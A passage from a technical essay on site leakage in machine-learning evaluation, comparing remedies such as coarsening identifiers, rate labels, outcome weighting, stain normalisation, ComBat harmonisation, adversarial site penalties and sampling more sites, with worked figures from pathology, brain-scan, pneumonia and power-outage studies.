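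Forward selection doesn't always remove variables that describe location. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, mapped the number of plant species across South America from ten climate variables and elevation. Selecting five of these variables raised R² from 0.47 to 0.52 on folds with matched distances, but R² under random folds was 0.71 both times, so random folds alone would have given no reason to prefer the smaller model. Meyer and Ludwig (2025), in *Introduction to CAST*, used the same kind of data with smaller forests and selected four variables, including elevation. Elevation mostly identified individual polygons near Marburg, but across a continent it affects which plants can grow. They warn that with so little data, slightly different settings may change the selection.

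### Dropping or coarsening identifiers

A researcher who knows which column identifies the group can delete it. Hashemi and colleagues deleted the ship number, which raised accuracy on new ships. Deleting the column fails when the other columns still identify the group.

Coarsening replaces the identifier with a category that many sites share. In the worked example, offsets account for 60 of the 100 units of variance and noise for 20. Suppose the 500 stations fall into 25 regions of 20, and stations in the same region are no more alike than any others. A model that learns each region's average offset has an R² of about 0.23 at known stations and 0.17 at new ones, compared with 0.80 and −0.40 for a model that uses the station number. Coarsening removes most of the gain at known stations along with the harm at new ones. If stations in a region do share part of their offset, the region is useful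 at new stations too.

The coarsening has to apply to the combination of columns, because two columns with 25 categories each can form 625 combinations, more than the number of stations.

### Changing the label

Changing the label can remove the offset between sites, so a model gains little from identifying the site. In the power-outage data, predicting the share of customers without power instead of the number nearly closed the performance gap between random splits and tests on left-out states.

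*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* reviews several earlier studies that predicted the logarithm of the number of customers without power, which doesn't remove the influence of county size. If a storm cuts off the same share of customers in two counties, one with 30,000 customers and the other with 500,000, the natural logarithms of the numbers cut off differ by 2.8. Doubling the number cut off in either county adds only 0.7, so the county still accounts for most of the variation.

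Predicting a rate works when its denominator is known everywhere, as the number of customers usually is. For temperature, which has no denominator, a researcher can predict the deviation from each station's average. A site-only baseline then scores zero, because every station's average deviation is zero. The average has to come from the training records alone, or the test labels leak into it.

Training a model to predict deviations from each station's average has two drawbacks. Converting a predicted deviation into a temperature requires the station's average, which is unknown for a new station until it has some records. The model also can't learn that high stations are colder, because each station's elevation stays the same while its deviations change from day to day. Deviations work well for questions such as whether tomorrow will be unusually hot, but they are a poor choice for mapping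 temperature in places without stations.

### Balancing outcomes across sites

If every site has the same share of positive cases, recognising the site no longer helps, as in the pneumonia experiment with equal prevalence.

Balancing real data means discarding much of it. Deleting negative images from the NIH data to match Mount Sinai's prevalence would leave about 2,600 of 110,767. Deleting positive images from Mount Sinai's data to match the NIH's prevalence would leave about 340 of 14,515.

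Weighting avoids deleting anything. Each record gets the weight

w = share of records from the site × share of records with the label / share of records with both

A positive image from the NIH then has a weight of 8.5 and one from Mount Sinai has a weight of 0.30, so the model depends heavily on the NIH's 1,353 positive images. Neither method works if a site has only one outcome, as two of the three sites in the walking data did.

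In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested how well dementia and milder impairment could be detected from brain scans. The AUC was 0.81 when one hospital supplied mostly patients and the other mostly healthy people, but 0.71 when each hospital supplied equal numbers of both. The samples contain different people, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much recognising the hospital had raised the AUC.

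### Stain normalisation

A researcher can also try to remove information about the site from the inputs instead of dropping them. For tumour slides, the usual method is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image towards a common reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours to those of the reference, and the Macenko method estimates the two stains separately and rescales each.

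Normalising the colours of tissue slides leaves much of the information that identifies the hospital. Howard and colleagues could still identify the submitting hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalisation method. The methods made the colours more alike but hardly affected texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Converting the slides to greyscale hid the hospital best, but it probably also discards biological information.

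Normalisation did help some predictions. Without it, 36% of the outcomes that were predictable with shared hospitals became undetectable once the hospitals were separate. With normalisation or random colour changes during training, 18 to 27% did, with the lowest share for Macenko normalisation. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for improving a model, but not as a substitute for separating hospitals in the test.

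Test results for foundation models are mixed. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance*, normalisation improved the accuracy of classifiers built on Virchow in all three tests on unfamiliar data, in one case from 0.78 to 0.88. It reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on UNI in two of the three tests, in one case from 0.72 to 0.59. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a study of 20 models in which normalising the stain and then correcting the embeddings for hospital did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

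Stain normalisation can also remove real signal. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that Macenko normalisation weakened the grouping of embeddings by slide in every model, but also weakened their grouping by disease to a lesser extent. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifts the embeddings even of models that are robust to staining, which suggests it changes more than colour.

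Sometimes a model needs normalised images simply because it was trained on them. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) compared normalised and unnormalised images from the same slides, and models did 2 to 12% worse on the unnormalised ones. The models had probably trained mostly on normalised images, so this result is weak evidence about whether they rely on the hospital.

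### Harmonisation

Harmonisation does a similar job for tables of measurements. The most common method, ComBat, treats any difference between sites as unwanted.

Suppose people at one site are about 25 years old and people at another are about 70, and a measure of grey matter averages 700 at the first site and 600 at the second. ComBat would treat this difference as an effect of the scanner and shift both averages to 650, which also removes the effect of age. The user can set ComBat to preserve differences that age explains, but this leaks the test labels if the model is meant to predict age.

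Nieto and colleagues measured both problems by predicting age from brain scans. They used four collections whose age ranges did not overlap, and then three whose ranges were the same. The table gives the average error in years:

| Harmonisation | Separate age ranges | Same age ranges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| Fitted on training data, ages not used | 15.93 | 6.04 |
| Fitted on training data, true ages of test people used | 4.28 | 6.15 |
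| Fitted on all data before splitting, true ages used | 3.82 | 6.03 |
| Fitted on training data, pretended ages for test people | 4.12 | 6.31 |

Harmonisation without the ages removed so much of the signal that the model predicted the average age for everyone. Most of the apparent gain of about two years in the third and fourth rows comes from using the test people's true ages, and fitting before the split adds another half a year. A paper that reported 3.82 would seem to show that harmonisation works, but nobody could reproduce that accuracy on a person of unknown age.

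When the age ranges were the same, harmonisation did no harm but helped little. Results were similar for predicting deaths among sepsis patients in 20 hospitals. When outcomes differed by hospital, harmonisation that did not account for the outcome lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.57, but when outcomes were balanced, the AUC was 0.72 with or without harmonisation.

The last row of the table is Nieto and colleagues' method, PrettYharmonize. It harmonises each test record once for each possible label, as if that label were the true one, and predicts from each version. A second model then combines the predictions. On simulated data with a site effect and no real signal, it cut accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, where guessing gives 50%, so it removed most of the site effect. On the brain scans, it matched the leaky methods without using the test people's true ages. But the test people came from the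 same sites as the training people, and the gain disappeared when the sites had the same age ranges. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about which ages each site had scanned.

According to *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), ComBat also cannot align two sites correctly if a variable such as age affects the measurements more strongly at one site than at the other.

Brain-scan embeddings carry information about the scanning site even after correction for differences between the people scanned. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), the site score in the deep layers of three networks kept at least 95% of its value after correction for age, sex and diagnosis. One of the three networks was untrained, so the site signal comes from the images and does not depend on training. In one of the two collections tested, the deepest layers, which researchers most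 often reuse, had the most information about the site and the least about the person. Age was best predicted from the middle layers (R² of 0.36 to 0.43, against 0.02 to 0.13 at the last stage). Using embeddings from the middle layers is therefore an easy improvement, but the site was still easier to predict than any clinical variable at every depth.

### Penalising site information during training

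Adversarial training tries to make the network itself discard the site. A second classifier tries to name the hospital from the network's internal representation, and training adjusts the network to reduce

error on the disease − λ × error on the hospital

so that the network improves by making the hospital harder to name. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small trainable layer of this kind to 11 existing image models and tested it on breast cancer slides from four hospitals. For UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for distinguishing two types of breast cancer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The other models showed a similar pattern, though the hospital AUC for Phikon-v2 was still 0.76.

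This is weaker evidence than it looks. For several models, accuracy in naming the hospital fell below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four, which suggests that the figures come from the classifier that the layer had trained against. A newly trained classifier might still identify the hospital. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports this problem in models that predict age. The built-in classifier became steadily worse at recovering the attributes that training was meant to hide, but a simple model fitted afterwards recovered a considerable part of them. Training only has to make one classifier fail, so the information can remain in a form that this classifier does not use. Zhang also did not test the models on a fifth hospital.

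Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) did use fresh probes in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer...*. They trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and Stanford, with and without the penalty, then fitted a simple pneumonia classifier to its output using NIH labels. The penalty lowered a site probe's accuracy from 0.989 to 0.850, where guessing gives 0.50. Pneumonia AUC on a separate labelled set, RSNA, was 0.78 without the penalty and 0.72 with it. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.096 instead of 0.020. AUC on the Stanford test images rose from 0.73 to 0.80, but only eight of those images showed pneumonia.

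A strong penalty necessarily conflicts with the task when outcome rates differ between sites. In the pneumonia data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's were positive. Exchanging site and diagnosis in the formula for the site-only baseline shows that the correct diagnosis alone distinguishes the hospitals with an AUC of ½(1 + 0.342 − 0.012) = 0.67. A representation with no information about the hospital therefore can't contain the diagnosis either. Applying the penalty separately to positive and negative cases would avoid the conflict. Zhang's sample was balanced across hospitals and cancer types, so the conflict could not appear there.

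### More sites instead of more records

The remedies so far work with the sites a researcher already has. Spreading the same number of records over more sites gives the model better information about what holds everywhere. Take a budget of 1,000 records in the worked example and a model that keeps the offsets in a separate term:

| Design | R² at known sites | R² at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 100 records each | 0.80 | 0.14 |
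| 100 sites, 10 records each | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The wider design loses 0.02 at known sites and gains 0.05 at new ones, where the limit is 0.20. The difference comes from the error in the overall level, which has a variance of 60/10 = 6 with 10 sites and 60/100 = 0.6 with 100.

The number of sites matters more when the model uses static covariates. In a linear model, each covariate adds roughly the same error again, because the model can learn its effect only from differences between sites. With ten covariates and 50 sites, the added error is about 11 × 60/50 = 13 units of variance, so the covariates must explain more than that to be worth including. With 500 sites, it is about 1.3. This may be why the model of 108 German wells predicted new wells best when it used none of its 18 covariates.

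Experiments in several fields suggest that training on more sites helps, although few of them separate the effect of more sites from that of more records. In the underwater recordings, doubling the number of ships helped more than doubling the hours of sound. For pneumonia, the network trained on two hospital systems had the highest AUC in Indiana, but it was also trained on more images than either of the others. Bouaziz and Chebouba found that a network trained on unlabelled images from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.78 on RSNA, compared with 0.67 for one trained on ordinary photographs, but they did not test the same number of images from one hospital. RSNA is also a poor test of performance at a new hospital, because its organisers took the images from the NIH collection.

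The outage data are limited by how few storms they contain. Another year of records from the same counties would add hundreds of days but perhaps only a few severe storms. The models reached an R² above 0.9 on their own training records, so a more flexible model would probably not help. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* recommends wider data coverage instead, and cites earlier work in which models trained on sufficiently diverse storms generalised better.

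New sites also have to differ from the old ones. If the offsets of every pair of S sites have correlation r, the sites determine the overall level only as well as S/(1 + (S − 1)r) uncorrelated sites would. Twenty stations in one valley with a correlation of 0.9 determine it only about as well as 1.1 uncorrelated stations would, however long their records are.
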